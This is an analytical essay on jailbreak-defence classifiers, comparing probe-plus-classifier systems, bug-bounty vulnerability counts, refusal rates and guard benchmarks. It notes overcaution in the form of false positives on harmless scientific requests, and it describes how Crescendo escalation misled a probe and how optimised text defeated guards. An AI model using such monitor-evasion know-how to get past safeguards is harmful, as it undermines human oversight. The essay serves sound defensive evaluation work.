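w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ), summed over all positions s

With the temperature τ set to 1, a position with a score of 2 gets about 400 times as much weight as one with a score of −4. This weighting matters when two training examples have the same opening but only one goes on to give harmful details. Equal weights would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the opening. With the weighting, low scores in the opening count for very little, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless and still give a high score when the harmful details appear. In a harmless reply, any high score gets most of the weight, so training pushes the probe to avoid false alarms.

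If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange as well. The system then combines both scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65, so a high probe score can outweigh a slightly negative classifier score. On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, a similar combination missed fewer attacks than either part alone, evidently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. All the detectors in that test judged prompt and response together, so the results don't show whether this works better than judging them separately.

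### Results for the later systems

| System | Chat model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Relative compute | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

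The two-stage system had almost the same vulnerability rate as the single exchange classifier and used less than a fifth of the compute. The production system had the lowest rate, but its lead over the two-stage system is not meaningful. If the two were equally robust, a split at least as favourable to the production system as one vulnerability against five would occur about half the time.

The three systems that judge whole exchanges had a combined eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the systems were equally robust, a split at least that favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time, by the same calculation as before. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison, although it still treats the queries as independent. The later systems also used newer classifiers, so the pooled result doesn't separate the effect of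 judging the reply in context from the effect of those newer classifiers.

Anthropic also changed the bounty before testing the last two systems. Queries no longer used up participants' credits, which may have encouraged more casual attempts and lowered the rate per query. Participants also received sample questions with rubrics, which probably made it easier to write a successful attack. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. The net effect of these changes on the rate is hard to guess.

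The production test involved an estimated 1,736 hours of work, or about 114 queries an hour. At that pace, many queries were probably automated or small variations on earlier ones. Finding one vulnerability in 198,000 queries therefore doesn't mean a carefully prepared new attack has a one in 198,000 chance of working. The single successful attack took 30 hours to develop.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that this was the longest minimum discovery time of any system. But the production system had only one vulnerability, so its minimum is the time for that one attack. The quickest of 13 attacks will usually take less time than a single attack, even if the systems are equally robust. The average high-risk vulnerability in the two-stage system took 33 hours to find, about as long as the one in the production system.

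The claims about universal jailbreaks also use different standards. No attack got the production system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The paper's weaker claim for the two-stage system is that no attack in the bounty got it to answer all eight in similar detail to an unguarded model. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

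### How often the production system refuses queries

The production system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a December 2025 shadow deployment, which scored real traffic without affecting it. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, so the rate for harmless queries could be slightly lower.

The first system's 0.38% is an increase in refusals per conversation, while the new system's 0.05% is a share of individual queries, so the 87% drop Anthropic presents compares two different measures. The new system's rate per conversation could be several times higher than 0.05%.

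The paper's own comparison is closer to like for like because it reports the share of queries refused for all four systems. That share fell from 0.073% with the separate classifiers to 0.050% with the production system, a drop of about 32%. Both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the production system.

An average over all traffic can also hide a higher rate of false positives for some users. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers they compared it with. They don't publish how often the production system flags such requests, so the system's effect on someone like the chemistry student in the 2025 tests is unknown.

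### How many of the attacks took several turns?

The paper doesn't report how many attacks took more than one turn, though its appendix on the red-teaming describes the questions, grading, rewards and query counts. The two kinds of attack that motivated the exchange classifier can both fit into a single message. All 13 vulnerabilities in the separate classifiers could have been single-turn attacks, or most could have been gradual escalation. The results therefore provide very little evidence about how well an exchange classifier detects gradual escalation.

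The comparison also doesn't include a classifier that screens each message on its own. The old input classifier already saw the earlier turns, so any gain comes from judging the reply together with its context.

A classifier that judges the prompt and response together could still help, because the final reply in a gradual escalation attack may look harmful only when read with the earlier questions. But those questions can also make a harmful reply look harmless.

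The probe is the part most likely to have this weakness. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, however, Crescendo conversations shifted these representations and misled a probe. Anthropic's probe had different training data and may not have the same problem. Replaying successful Crescendo attacks against Anthropic's probe and reporting the results for each number of turns would test this directly.

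### Guards that read the request alone or with the reply

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards unrelated to Anthropic's system on examples that language models had generated from more than 150 published safety policies. Each harmless example was made by changing the purpose of a harmful one with as few edits as possible, so that the sensitive wording remained. One test gave the guards only the user's request, and the other also included the model's reply.

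Kang and colleagues compared 14 guards, leaving out five that did very poorly. With the reply included, 12 guards had a higher F1 on examples about computer code, and 13 did on examples about cybersecurity. The table shows recall and false positives for six guards from different developers, on requests to exploit software vulnerabilities and requests for practices that the EU AI Act restricts. In each cell, the first figure is for the request alone and the second is for the request with the reply. For the EU AI Act, the second figure is calculated from the published result for requests alone and the published average of the two tests.

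| Guard | Software vulnerabilities, recall | Software vulnerabilities, false positives | EU AI Act, recall | EU AI Act, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 52% → 72% | 5% → 0% | 41% → 36% | 84% → 9% |
| WildGuard | 74% → 88% | 35% → 52% | 74% → 72% | 92% → 67% |
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 90% → 95% | 50% → 0% | 76% → 65% | 89% → 14% |
| MDJudge 2 | 90% → 95% | 43% → under 1% | 76% → 67% | 83% → 19% |
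| Aegis Defensive | 77% → 93% | 33% → 13% | 63% → 62% | 89% → 48% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 61% → 84% | 29% → 24% | 28% → 26% | 54% → 15% |

On software vulnerabilities, all six guards caught more harmful examples when they judged the reply along with the prompt, and all except WildGuard raised fewer false alarms. On the EU AI Act, their average recall fell by about 5 percentage points, but their average false-positive rate fell from 82% to 29%. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern for single prompts.

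The gains were smaller for requests about malware, where the same guards' average recall and false-positive rate each changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. These requests may already have been clear enough to judge without a reply.

On the EU AI Act data, all six guards did worse than random guessing when they read only the requests, flagging harmless ones more often than harmful ones. The harmless requests probably contained more alarming vocabulary, while many of the harmful ones described a prohibited practice in ordinary business language. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting a problem that is unusually severe in this generated data.

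Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the richer context in a conversation. A simpler explanation is that a harmful reply is often easy to recognise without the request. Scoring the replies alone would show which explanation is right, but their comparison doesn't include that. Their comparison also differs from Anthropic's, in which the old system already checked the reply, but without the input.

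The benchmark includes conversations in which the user gradually reveals a harmful aim, but the results don't separate them from shorter exchanges. The comparison also replays fixed conversations, without an attacker who could adapt. Adaptation can make some guards much less effective. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues took harmful examples that five of the best guards had all flagged and added text optimised to mislead a guard. Granite Guardian (5B), one of the guards that gained most from including the reply, then missed 92.8% of the examples on average, while WildGuard missed 19.8%.
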